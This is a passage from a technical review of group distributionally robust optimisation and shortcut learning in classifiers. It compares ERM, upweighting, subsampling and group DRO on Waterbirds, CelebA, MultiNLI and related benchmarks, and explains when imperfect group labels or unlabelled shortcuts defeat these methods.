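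Group DRO can do little at that point. If a network gives the correct label a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the score for that label has size $1-p$. At $p = 0.999$, the loss and the gradient are both about 0.001. A tenfold group weight raises the gradient to only 0.01, whereas a misclassified photograph with $p = 0.1$ has a gradient of 0.9 at ordinary weight. The group weights also barely change. With $\eta_q = 1$, a difference of 0.002 between the losses of two groups changes the ratio of their weights by 0.2% per round.

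The same problem appears when a developer tries to repair a finished model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied group DRO to classifiers that had already been trained normally. Their losses were often so small at the start that the networks' weights hardly changed.

The table shows Sagawa and colleagues' results as percentages, with ERM before the slash and group DRO after it.

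| Setting | Dataset | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 / 94.7 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 41.1 / 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 99.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 / 96.6 | 35.7 / 97.5 | 21.3 / 84.6 |
| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 95.8 / 93.5 | 40.4 / 93.4 | 37.8 / 86.7 |
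| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 / 93.2 | 7.1 / 74.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 / 91.8 | 14.2 / 85.1 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 / 81.4 | 78.6 / 83.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

In the standard setting, group DRO did not change worst-group accuracy on CelebA and raised it by only 0.7 points on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 17 points, although the networks trained with and without group DRO both fitted every training photograph. Sagawa and colleagues write that the two methods performed similarly in this setting, which doesn't match their figures for Waterbirds. Perhaps group DRO influenced what the network learned in the early epochs, when the losses were still high, and some of that influence lasted. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, but it shows that a network can reach zero training error in more than one way.

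### A strong weight penalty or early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues then raised $\lambda$ to 1.0 on Waterbirds (10,000 times the usual value) and 0.1 on CelebA (1,000 times). In a separate experiment they kept the standard penalty but stopped training early, after one epoch for the image networks.

Regularisation alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. On Waterbirds, it fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. A regularised network cannot memorise the exceptions, so it makes some errors, and under ERM these fall in the smallest groups, where they raise the average loss least. With the strong penalty, group DRO reached 97.5% accuracy on its worst training group, compared with 35.7% for ERM. Most of that advantage carried over to new photographs.

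The size of group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy depends on the baseline. On Waterbirds, group DRO with early stopping beat ERM with early stopping by 79 points, but it beat the best ERM network in the table by only 26. Its gain over the best ERM network was 47 points on CelebA and about 12 on MultiNLI. When both methods used early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was between 0.6 and 2.8 points below ERM's.

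The two forms of regularisation are not interchangeable. On MultiNLI, early stopping produced the whole gain in worst-group accuracy. A stronger weight penalty gave worst-group accuracy similar to or worse than that of BERT without any penalty.

Recent results are also mixed. *STaR-DRO* (2026) trained the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a variant of group DRO. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and increasing it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss in all nine groups. In *Rank2Replace* (2026), raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.1 improved group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but reduced it from 58.3% to 49.3% at a learning rate of 0.001. Developers therefore have to tune weight decay and learning rate together, and they need validation data with group labels to see whether the rare groups have benefited.

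### Adjusting for group size

Even a strong penalty leaves some overfitting, and it affects small groups most. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds network, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test data in the smallest group but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding an estimate of the expected deterioration to each group's training loss:

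$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $\hat L_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. The square root comes from standard bounds in learning theory, in which the gap between training and test loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_g}$.

With $C = 2$, the best value for Waterbirds, the adjustment is $2/\sqrt{56} \approx 0.27$ for waterbirds on land and $2/\sqrt{3498} \approx 0.03$ for landbirds on land. The small group therefore counts as worse than the large one until its training loss is about 0.23 lower. These adjustments affect which group has the highest adjusted loss in group DRO, whereas in ERM they would only add a constant to the average loss.

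The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. With $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the network overcompensated, doing better on the small groups but worse on the large ones.

### Comparison with upweighting

A simpler way to help rare groups is to sample every group equally often, with no further adjustment during training. Sagawa and colleagues compared this method, called upweighting, with ERM and group DRO, choosing the penalty and stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Upweighting reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for ERM. Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%, but by a rough calculation neither lead over upweighting exceeds two standard errors.

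The large difference was on MultiNLI, where upweighting scored 64.8%, ERM 66.4% and group DRO 77.7%. Weighting groups equally works well when they are equally hard to fit, but on MultiNLI it seems to have put too much emphasis on the rare group and too little on the others. Group DRO instead shifts weight away from a group once its loss has fallen.

In the regression example with two environments, a fixed set of weights reproduced the group DRO solution. Such weights exist for convex losses in general, though finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, they may not exist. Suppose three models are available, with losses on two groups of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Group DRO selects the third because it has the lowest worst-group loss. Minimising a weighted average never selects it, because one of the other two always has an average loss of at most 0.5.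 Sagawa and colleagues use a similar counterexample.

### Why memorisation favours the shortcut

A network that fits every training photograph could in principle rely on the bird and memorise only the photographs in which the bird is hard to recognise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, asked why this does not happen. They varied the size of the model and used upweighting instead of group DRO because it is easier to analyse.

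On CelebA, they trained a small image network at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the width grew, training error fell to zero and average test error improved, but worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they fitted a linear classifier to random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations. Models large enough to fit all the data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

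Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise few examples. Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 training photographs the background matches the label, and that the bird, as far as the model can make it out, gives the right answer in 800. A model that follows the background can reach zero training error by memorising the other 50 photographs, while a model that follows the bird has to memorise 200.

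Upweighting makes each of the 50 exceptions more important but does not change these counts. Once the model has memorised the exceptions, their losses are near zero whatever their weight. The memorised details don't help on new photographs, so the model relies on the background.

A linear model makes the preference precise. Each input has one core feature, one shortcut feature and $N$ random noise features. When $N$ is much larger than the number of examples, the noise identifies each example, so the model can put weight on one example's noise and change its prediction for that example without affecting any other. Each example memorised this way adds to the squared length of the weight vector, $\lVert w\rVert^2$.

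Logistic regression without a penalty, if it runs long enough, approaches the separating classifier with the largest margin. This is the same as the shortest weight vector $w$ that satisfies $y_i (w \cdot x_i) \ge 1$ for every example. With $n$ examples, $n_{\min}$ of them in the minority groups, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Sagawa and colleagues proved the following bounds for a very precise shortcut and a noisy core feature:

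$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

The $\gamma$s are positive constants. The first bound holds for some classifier that ignores the core feature, and the second holds for every classifier that ignores the shortcut. When the minority is small enough, the classifier that uses the shortcut has the shorter weight vector, so training selects it.

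The full theorem also covers classifiers that use both features. It shows that the overparameterised model's worst-group error is at least two thirds, compared with less than a quarter for a model without noise columns in a similar case. The proof needs at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, a far more extreme imbalance than in Waterbirds. In simulations with a more ordinary 90% majority, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. Larger models did better when the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the shortcut with noise. Memorisation is therefore harmful only when the shortcut is informative and the minority is small.

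### Why changing the weights leads back to ERM

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, in several settings, group DRO reaches the same solution as upweighting, even though it keeps changing its weights while upweighting keeps them fixed. Their result covers any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and lowers the weighted loss, as long as each weight settles at a positive value.

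For a linear model with squared loss, each step of gradient descent is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i q_i\,(\theta \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

Each step is a linear combination of the training inputs, whatever the weights $q_i$, so the parameters move away from the starting point only within the span of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point the parameters can reach in this way fits every example. All such methods that reach zero training loss from the same start therefore arrive at that point.

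An example with two photographs shows how this affects the shortcut. Each input has a core feature, a shortcut feature and a fingerprint. A waterbird on water is $(1, 1, 0)$ and a waterbird on land is $(1, -1, 1)$, and the target for both is 1. The weights $(1, 0, 0)$ fit both perfectly using the core feature alone. But gradient descent from zero always ends at $(5/6, 1/6, 1/3)$, which still uses the shortcut and partly memorises the second photograph. Giving that photograph a hundred times the weight in the loss changes the path and speed of descent but not the final weights.

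Zhai and colleagues also ran ERM, upweighting and group DRO on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 weights, and all three methods produced the same weights. They then extended the theorem to wide neural networks, where the predictions of ERM and any reweighting method become arbitrarily close as the width grows. With the logistic loss, the weights of a linear classifier grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the same maximum-margin classifier for all the methods.

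A weight penalty breaks this equivalence only if it is strong enough to stop the training loss from approaching zero. For wide networks with squared loss, if the regularised network still reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the digit experiment, all three methods still converged to the same weights with a penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10. The theorem agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' results on CelebA, where the usual penalty had no effect but one 1,000 times as strong did.

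Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions are strong. In networks as wide as it requires, the internal features barely change during training, unlike in a typical ResNet50. The theorem also assumes that training continues indefinitely, so it does not rule out gains from early stopping or the 17-point gain on Waterbirds after 300 epochs. The result also depends on the loss. Zhai and colleagues point to a modified classification loss that falls off more slowly for confident predictions, and under this loss the weights do affect which linear classifier training converges to.

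### Malign overfitting

These results leave open whether a different algorithm could fit all the training data and still avoid the shortcut. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) showed in *Malign Overfitting* that in some linear problems no algorithm can do both. The title refers to "benign overfitting", the observation that large networks often generalise well on average even though they fit their training data perfectly.

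In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and an input from environment $e$ equals $y\mu_c + y\theta_e\mu_s$ plus random noise. The vector $\mu_c$ is the core signal, $\mu_s$ is the shortcut, and $\theta_e$ sets the shortcut's strength and direction in that environment. The training data come from two environments. A classifier has a low "robust error" if it does well for every $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, including values that reverse the shortcut.

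Wald and colleagues proved that in some settings of this kind, an invariant classifier exists and fits all the training data, but no algorithm can find it by fitting the data. With 99% probability, any classifier learned from these data that separates them with a given margin has a robust error of at least one half. This holds for every learning rule, including group DRO.

The proof starts from the fact that, in a space with many more dimensions than examples, only the part of the classifier built from the training examples is useful, so we can write it as $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. Suppose $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sums of the coefficients $\beta_i$ in the two environments. Ignoring noise, the classifier's core component is $B_1 + B_2$ and its shortcut component is $B_1 + 0.5B_2$. Cancelling the shortcut while keeping the core component positive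 requires $B_1$ to be negative, but fitting every example in the first environment with a margin forces $B_1$ to be positive.

The same difficulty arose with unlimited data, where mixtures of environments could not cancel the shortcut but negative weights could. Wald and colleagues' remedy also uses negative weights. They train a separate classifier for each environment, using half of its data, which gives approximately $w_1 = \mu_c + \mu_s$ and $w_2 = \mu_c + 0.5\mu_s$. They then use the other half to combine the two classifiers, requiring positive examples to have similar average scores in both environments. In this example, the combination $w_2 - 0.5w_1$ equals $0.5\mu_c$, which removes the shortcut. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it has no capacity to memorise.

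In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, group DRO, IRM and three other methods beat ERM when there were few dimensions. Once these methods could fit all the data, their robust accuracy approached ERM's, while the two-stage method continued to work. On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues tested a penalty on the difference in waterbird error rates between the two backgrounds. The penalty stopped working when the model had enough features to fit every example. The two-stage version reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

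The theorem shows that difficult problems of this kind exist, but not that every dataset is one. It also doesn't cover most cases in which the shortcut clearly reverses in an environment with plenty of data.

### Throwing data away

If training favours the solution with less to memorise, a developer can change how much memorisation each solution requires by removing examples. In the illustration with 1,000 photographs, 50 had the wrong background. If the developer keeps those and only 50 of the others, the background fails on 50 of the remaining 100, while the bird is unclear in about 20, so relying on the bird requires less memorisation.

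In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted network trained on the full dataset. The two networks had almost the same average error. After subsampling, increasing model size lowered worst-group error instead of raising it.

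*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason why equalising group sizes lowers worst-group error. A maximum-margin classifier depends on the most extreme examples, and when data have heavy tails, a larger group contains more extreme ones. Equal group sizes remove this imbalance.

Subsampling is therefore a direct alternative to group DRO. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the two methods on the three standard datasets and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The shortcut in CivilComments is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. For each method and dataset, they ran 50 combinations of settings five times each. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, and its last row shows how the average changed when they allowed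 only a weak penalty and no early stopping.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |
| Change with weak regularisation | −9.4 | −12.0 | −1.5 | −10.3 |

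Group DRO had the best average across the four datasets, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling was also about seven times faster and hardly needed regularisation. The theory predicts that it would need little, because subsampling changes which examples the network has to fit.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its shortcut is mild. Only about 7% of its training examples have a negation word in the hypothesis, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Full balancing discards a lot of data to remove this small problem, while group DRO can adjust in proportion to it. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that upweighting failed on the same dataset.

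The ERM column matters just as much for interpreting the original experiments. ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, up from 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' own tuned comparison, and 79.7% on CelebA, up from 47.8%. Idrissi and colleagues searched over more settings, including the batch size, and their best ERM runs on Waterbirds used batches of four images instead of 128. Against this baseline, group DRO's lead on Waterbirds shrinks to 1.6 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the group DRO result. ERM still benefited from group labels in the validation set, which were used to choose its settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, ERM lost 15.6 points across the four datasets and group DRO lost 14.9.

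Results for group DRO also vary between studies. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which group DRO reached only 78.6% on Waterbirds. The paper's figure for CelebA, 89.0%, is close to the original result.

### Larger pretrained models

The 2020 experiments suggest that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but they used small networks and linear classifiers. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, instead fine-tuned pretrained image and language models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. They used ERM without early stopping, and sometimes balanced the classes but never the groups.

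With the right kind of class balancing, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. The improvement was up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among models that did not. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept rising well beyond the size at which models could fit all the training data, but on CivilComments it fell slightly after that point. Without class balancing, or with the wrong kind, increasing model size either had no effect on worst-group accuracy or reduced it.

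Which kind of class balancing works best depends on which class contains the rare group. On CelebA, sampling blond and dark-haired people equally often made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the network trains on the same few blond men repeatedly. Removing dark-haired people worked better. On Waterbirds, removing landbirds did harm because it discarded some of the few landbirds on water. A mixture of removing and resampling worked best there, with 81.1% worst-group accuracy.

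These results narrow the earlier conclusion by showing that fitting every training example does not always lead to heavy reliance on the shortcut. In the memorisation account, that reliance depends on how many examples the core feature leaves unexplained, and a network with good pretrained features may recognise most birds from the start. That would explain why size helps here, although LaBonte and colleagues do not explain why the datasets differ. Their experiments do not include group DRO, so they do not show whether group DRO would still need strong regularisation in such networks.

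### What regularisation contributes

If a network can't memorise its training examples, it can lower the loss of its worst training group only by using features that work throughout that group, and such features usually work on new members of the group too. By limiting memorisation, regularisation therefore lets group DRO's worst-group performance on the training data generalise to test data. It doesn't determine which of those features the network uses, and later probes of trained networks found that strong regularisation does not improve the features they learn.

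A weight penalty does not depend on which feature is the core one. Suppose a core feature with values $\pm 1$ and an unlabelled shortcut with values $\pm 3$ both predict the label perfectly in every group. A linear model gives them weights $a$ and $b$, so its output for a positive example is $a + 3b$. Among all weights that produce an output of 1, the penalty $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest at $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$. The core feature then contributes 0.1 to the output and the shortcut 0.9. If the shortcut's sign reverses, the output becomes $-0.8$ and the prediction is wrong.

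Early stopping gives the same split, because gradient descent from zero increases $b$ three times as fast as $a$ from the first step. Group DRO cannot correct this split, because all the groups have the same loss. If the core feature were larger, both forms of regularisation would favour it, but only because of its size.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for ERM between reliance on a shortcut and test loss on data like the training data. Using the shortcut can lower that loss, so a developer who tunes regularisation on ordinary validation data may choose a setting that keeps the shortcut. With group labels in the validation data, the developer can detect this, but only for the labelled shortcut. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the benchmarks' spurious correlations.

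A regulariser can target a particular shortcut if group labels identify it. Park and colleagues use these labels to compute the average internal representation of each group. The difference between the averages for the two backgrounds within one class gives a "spurious direction", and the difference between the averages for the two classes on one background gives a "core direction". Their training objective penalises a classifier for relying on the spurious direction and rewards it for relying on the core direction. Classifiers trained this way reached 91.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. However, an unlabelled shortcut that separates the classes on each background would form part of the core direction, and the objective would reward the classifier for using it.

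## Experiments in which the group labels miss a shortcut

In Sagawa and colleagues' main experiments, the developer knew the shortcut and labelled it correctly on every training example. Other experiments have trained group DRO with labels that were wrong, incomplete or badly combined, then measured accuracy on the correct groups. The results range from a small loss of accuracy to no improvement over ERM.

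### A related label in place of the right one

Sagawa and colleagues ran the first of these tests on CelebA with the strong weight penalty. Instead of gender, they gave group DRO a related attribute, whether the person is wearing lipstick. They also added four distracting attributes: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with hair colour, the five attributes form 64 groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it had the true gender labels and 37.8% for ERM.

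Lipstick is a good substitute because it separates most of the women from the men. Suppose that 80% of the women in CelebA wear lipstick and none of the men do. Men then make up 23% of the blond people without lipstick, compared with 6% of all blond people. When the model fails on blond people without lipstick, group DRO increases the weight on that group, including the blond men in it. The four distracting attributes split the groups further, but group DRO can still increase the weight on the smaller groups that contain many blond men.

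### Robust features and imperfect groups

Zhou and colleagues designed groups in which the rare cases cannot gain weight in this way. They began by defining what a robust model should learn. Let $T(X)$ be a summary of the input, such as a network's internal representation. The summary is sufficient for the label if the rest of the input adds nothing to it:

$$p(y \mid T(x), x) = p(y \mid T(x))$$

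A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. A minimal one therefore keeps everything that helps to predict the label and discards the rest.

Which features help to predict the label depends on the data, so Zhou and colleagues define robust features using an ideal distribution. In this distribution, every combination of label and shortcut value is equally common, for every shortcut, real or hypothetical. The robust features $T$ are the minimal sufficient statistic under this distribution. A representation $T'$ contains spurious features if $T$ does not fully determine it, or $H_{\text{ideal}}(T' \mid T) > 0$, where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Their example is the pair "Don't worry" and "Be calm", which have the same meaning, but only the first contains a negation, so the meaning does not determine whether a negation is present.

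If the training data differ from the ideal distribution only in how often each input occurs, and no input is missing, the minimal sufficient statistic is provably the same for both. Real datasets lack some inputs. For example, if every waterbird in the training photographs stood on water and every landbird on land, a representation that kept only the background could be minimal and sufficient for the training data.

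Group DRO can make up for a skewed dataset if its uncertainty set includes the ideal distribution. The set includes it if each group contains a single combination of label and shortcut value, for all the shortcuts that matter. Zhou and colleagues call this a clean partition. In an imperfect partition, groups contain several combinations, and no mixture of the groups equals the ideal distribution. Zhou and colleagues' simplest example has a binary label, a binary shortcut and two groups of equal size.

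| | Shortcut is 0 | Shortcut is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | half label 0, half label 1 | all label 1 |
| Group 2 | all label 0 | half label 0, half label 1 |

Assume both shortcut values are equally common in each group, and let $q$ be the weight on group 1. The share of examples with label 1 is $0.5q$ when the shortcut is 0 and $0.5 + 0.5q$ when it is 1. The difference is 0.5 for every $q$, so no mixture weakens the shortcut. A model that follows the shortcut is 75% accurate in both groups. The two losses are equal, so the group weights do not change, even though the model is wrong on every example where label and shortcut disagree.

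Zhou and colleagues built imperfect partitions of three datasets:

- **CelebA**, in two groups. One contained all the blond women, as many dark-haired women and nearly all the dark-haired men. The other contained all the blond men, as many dark-haired men and the remaining dark-haired women.
- **MultiNLI**, in three groups. One had no negations. In another, *nobody* and *nothing* always went with contradiction while *no* and *never* never did, and the last group had the opposite pattern. Raising the weight of either group with negations therefore strengthens one of the two links.
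- **A corpus of 100,000 tweets** labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal, in which the shortcut is the dialect of English, as estimated by a classifier. The groups were the four dialects, regardless of label.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on the clean groups, averaged over five runs. The last column is for group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), their remedy.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, clean groups | Group DRO, imperfect groups | GC-DRO, imperfect groups |
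|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1 | 86.1 | 42.9 | 82.9 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 | 77.9 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| Tweets | 34.3 | 56.0 | 35.2 | 48.4 |

With imperfect groups, group DRO stayed within three points of ERM on every dataset. GC-DRO did much better because it gives each example its own weight on top of the group weight. It raises the weights of the highest-loss examples in each group, and the fraction of examples it raises is smaller in larger groups. It can therefore raise the weights of blond men without also raising those of the dark-haired women in the same group.

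GC-DRO's average accuracy on CelebA was 89.3%, 6.5 points lower than group DRO's on the same groups. Zhou and colleagues chose every method's settings by its accuracy on the clean groups in the validation data, which still required someone to know what the shortcut was.

### Which groupings help

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) considered Zhou and colleagues' groups somewhat unrealistic and tested groupings that a developer might plausibly choose. They modelled their study on a chest X-ray classifier that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Balancing the training data by sex had not helped. Later work traced the difference in accuracy to chest drains and electrocardiogram wires, which the classifier used as signs of disease and which were not equally common in men and women.

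To imitate this, they gave each of four datasets a label, a shortcut and a second attribute. In the X-ray dataset, the label is fluid around the lungs, the shortcut is a pacemaker and the second attribute is the patient's sex. The shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of the training examples for one sex and 80% for the other, but in only half of the test examples. The other three datasets use the same proportions and contain handwritten digits, CelebA faces and online comments.

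They trained group DRO and upweighting with 15 groupings and three random seeds each. The table shows accuracy on whichever value of the second attribute was worse, averaged over both methods and all four datasets. It also shows how close a mixture of the groups could come to the unbiased test distribution. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. (The figures match the divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order from the printed formula.)

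| Groups based on | Lowest possible divergence | Worse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (ERM) | 0.527 | 70.5 |
| random assignment | 0.527 | 69.3 |
| second attribute | 0.527 | 69.4 |
| second attribute and label | 0.527 | 69.9 |
| shortcut | 0.527 | 69.6 |
| whether shortcut and label agree | 0.113 | 77.2 |
| shortcut and label | 0.113 | 77.9 |
| shortcut and label, half the group labels unreliable | 0.118 | 74.1 |
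| shortcut, label and second attribute | 0 | 79.2 |

A developer who saw that a model did worse on one sex would probably form groups by sex. Grouping by sex brought no benefit here, while grouping by the shortcut and the label, without sex, raised accuracy for the worse-off sex by more than seven points. In these averages, the losses from unhelpful groupings are smaller than the variation between runs. But in the separate experiments, which included two methods besides group DRO and upweighting, grouping by the second attribute reduced test performance in 10 of 16 combinations of dataset and method.

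The divergence predicted performance well. Its correlation with group DRO's test performance on CelebA was −0.83 across the groupings. Alloula and colleagues used settings tuned for ERM throughout, including a weak weight penalty of 0.0001, so stronger regularisation might have increased group DRO's gains from the good groupings.

### Why some imperfect labels work and others fail

Changing the proportions of the groups doesn't change the data within each one. If the groups are the two sexes, the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of one and 80% of the other, so it agrees in at least 80% of any mixture of the two. Grouping by the shortcut alone also fails because 87.5% of the training patients with a pacemaker have the label that the pacemaker predicts, and giving that group more or less weight doesn't change this share. The dialect groups in Zhou and colleagues' experiment have the same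 flaw.

When the groups also depend on the label, the examples where the shortcut is wrong get their own weight. Two groups are enough, one where the shortcut and the label agree and one where they disagree. If both groups have equal weight, the shortcut is right on half of the weighted data.

The labels don't have to be accurate for this to work. Lipstick is a noisy label for gender, and in Alloula and colleagues' tests, group DRO and upweighting still beat ERM when half of the group labels were unreliable. The group meant for the exceptions then also contains ordinary cases, but it still has a higher share of exceptions than the other groups. The favourable result with lipstick is therefore compatible with the failures with imperfect groups, because changing the group weights can greatly weaken the shortcut with lipstick but not in most of the other cases.

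Zhou and colleagues' CelebA groups show that it is not always enough for a suitable mixture to exist. Based on the group sizes they report, putting 31% of the weight on the group with the blond women and 69% on the group with the blond men gives a mixture in which 8% of the men and 8% of the women are blond. Gender then does not predict hair colour, although the four combinations of gender and hair colour are still far from equally common.

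Nothing makes group DRO settle on that mixture. Blond hair is the rarer label there, so a classifier that used only hair would probably have a higher loss on blond people. They make up 21% of the group with the blond women and only 3% of the group with the blond men, so the group with the blond women would have the higher loss and gain weight. Every man in that group has dark hair, so the added weight restores the shortcut. This violates the second condition for recovering the core relation, that the groups in the mixture must be equally hard for a model that uses only the core feature.

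### Two shortcuts, only one of them labelled

Correct labels for one shortcut do not help with another that nobody has labelled. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with a dataset they built called UrbanCars. Each picture shows a car against a background, such as an alley or a forest road, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. The background and the object are both shortcuts. Each agrees with the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of the other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the images, or about 20.

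Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects those rare images, so Li and colleagues measured three gaps instead. Each gap is how far accuracy falls below the average on data like the training data when the background, the object or both are misleading. For ERM, the gaps were 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points. The model fails badly only when both shortcuts are wrong, because each largely compensates for the other.

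When group DRO removes only one of the two shortcuts, accuracy can fall on images where the other is misleading. Suppose the model can classify a car correctly 80% of the time from what it can make out of the car's shape. An ideal classifier adds the log-odds of independent clues. Shape contributes $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, and the background and the object contribute $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ each. If only the background is misleading, its contribution cancels the object's, so the prediction depends on shape and accuracy is 80%. If the developer forms groups from the object and the label, group DRO drops the object and keeps the background, as in the earlier example with an unlabelled shortcut. The background then outweighs the shape, and accuracy on the same images falls from 80% to zero.

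Li and colleagues compare the pattern to Whac-A-Mole, in which reducing one shortcut increases reliance on others. In the calculation, however, the background counts for 2.94 both before and after. The model fails because it has lost the clue that compensated for the background, so a wider gap does not prove that the model relies more on the remaining shortcut.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proved for a simplified linear model that neutralising one more shortcut never reduces accuracy on the worst combination of misleading shortcuts, but can turn a correct answer into a wrong one in groups where that shortcut was helping. Alavi then tested this prediction on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, by editing the images so that a shortcut no longer predicted the label.

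| Shortcut neutralised | Accuracy when only the other shortcut misleads, before | The same, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| background | 97.3 | 93.5 | 66.5 | 93.4 |
| watermark | 91.9 | 86.2 | 66.5 | 85.8 |

The results match the prediction. Neutralising either shortcut lowered accuracy by four to six points on examples where only the other shortcut was misleading, but improved accuracy on the worst group. Neutralising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

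Group DRO does much better on UrbanCars when it has group labels. Alavi measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 20.0% for ERM. The remaining difficulty is that some groups have too few examples. In a harder test, Alavi added four artificial shortcuts to 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time, so the expected number of training pictures in which all four disagreed with it was 0.05. Group DRO reached 34.4% on the worst group, compared with 70.9% for a network trained on images edited to randomise all four shortcuts.

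A benchmark with one labelled shortcut would not reveal most of these failures. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that evaluations in general confirm that a model avoids specific known shortcuts, but not that it uses features relevant to the task.

### Small groups that are not representative

Group DRO can also fail when every group label is correct. It assumes that each group's training examples resemble its test examples, which is doubtful for a group of 56 photographs. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* by changing only the smallest group. On CelebA, the blond men in the training data wore no glasses and those in the test data did. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds at test time. On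 coloured handwritten digits, they rotated the smallest group's test images by 90 degrees.

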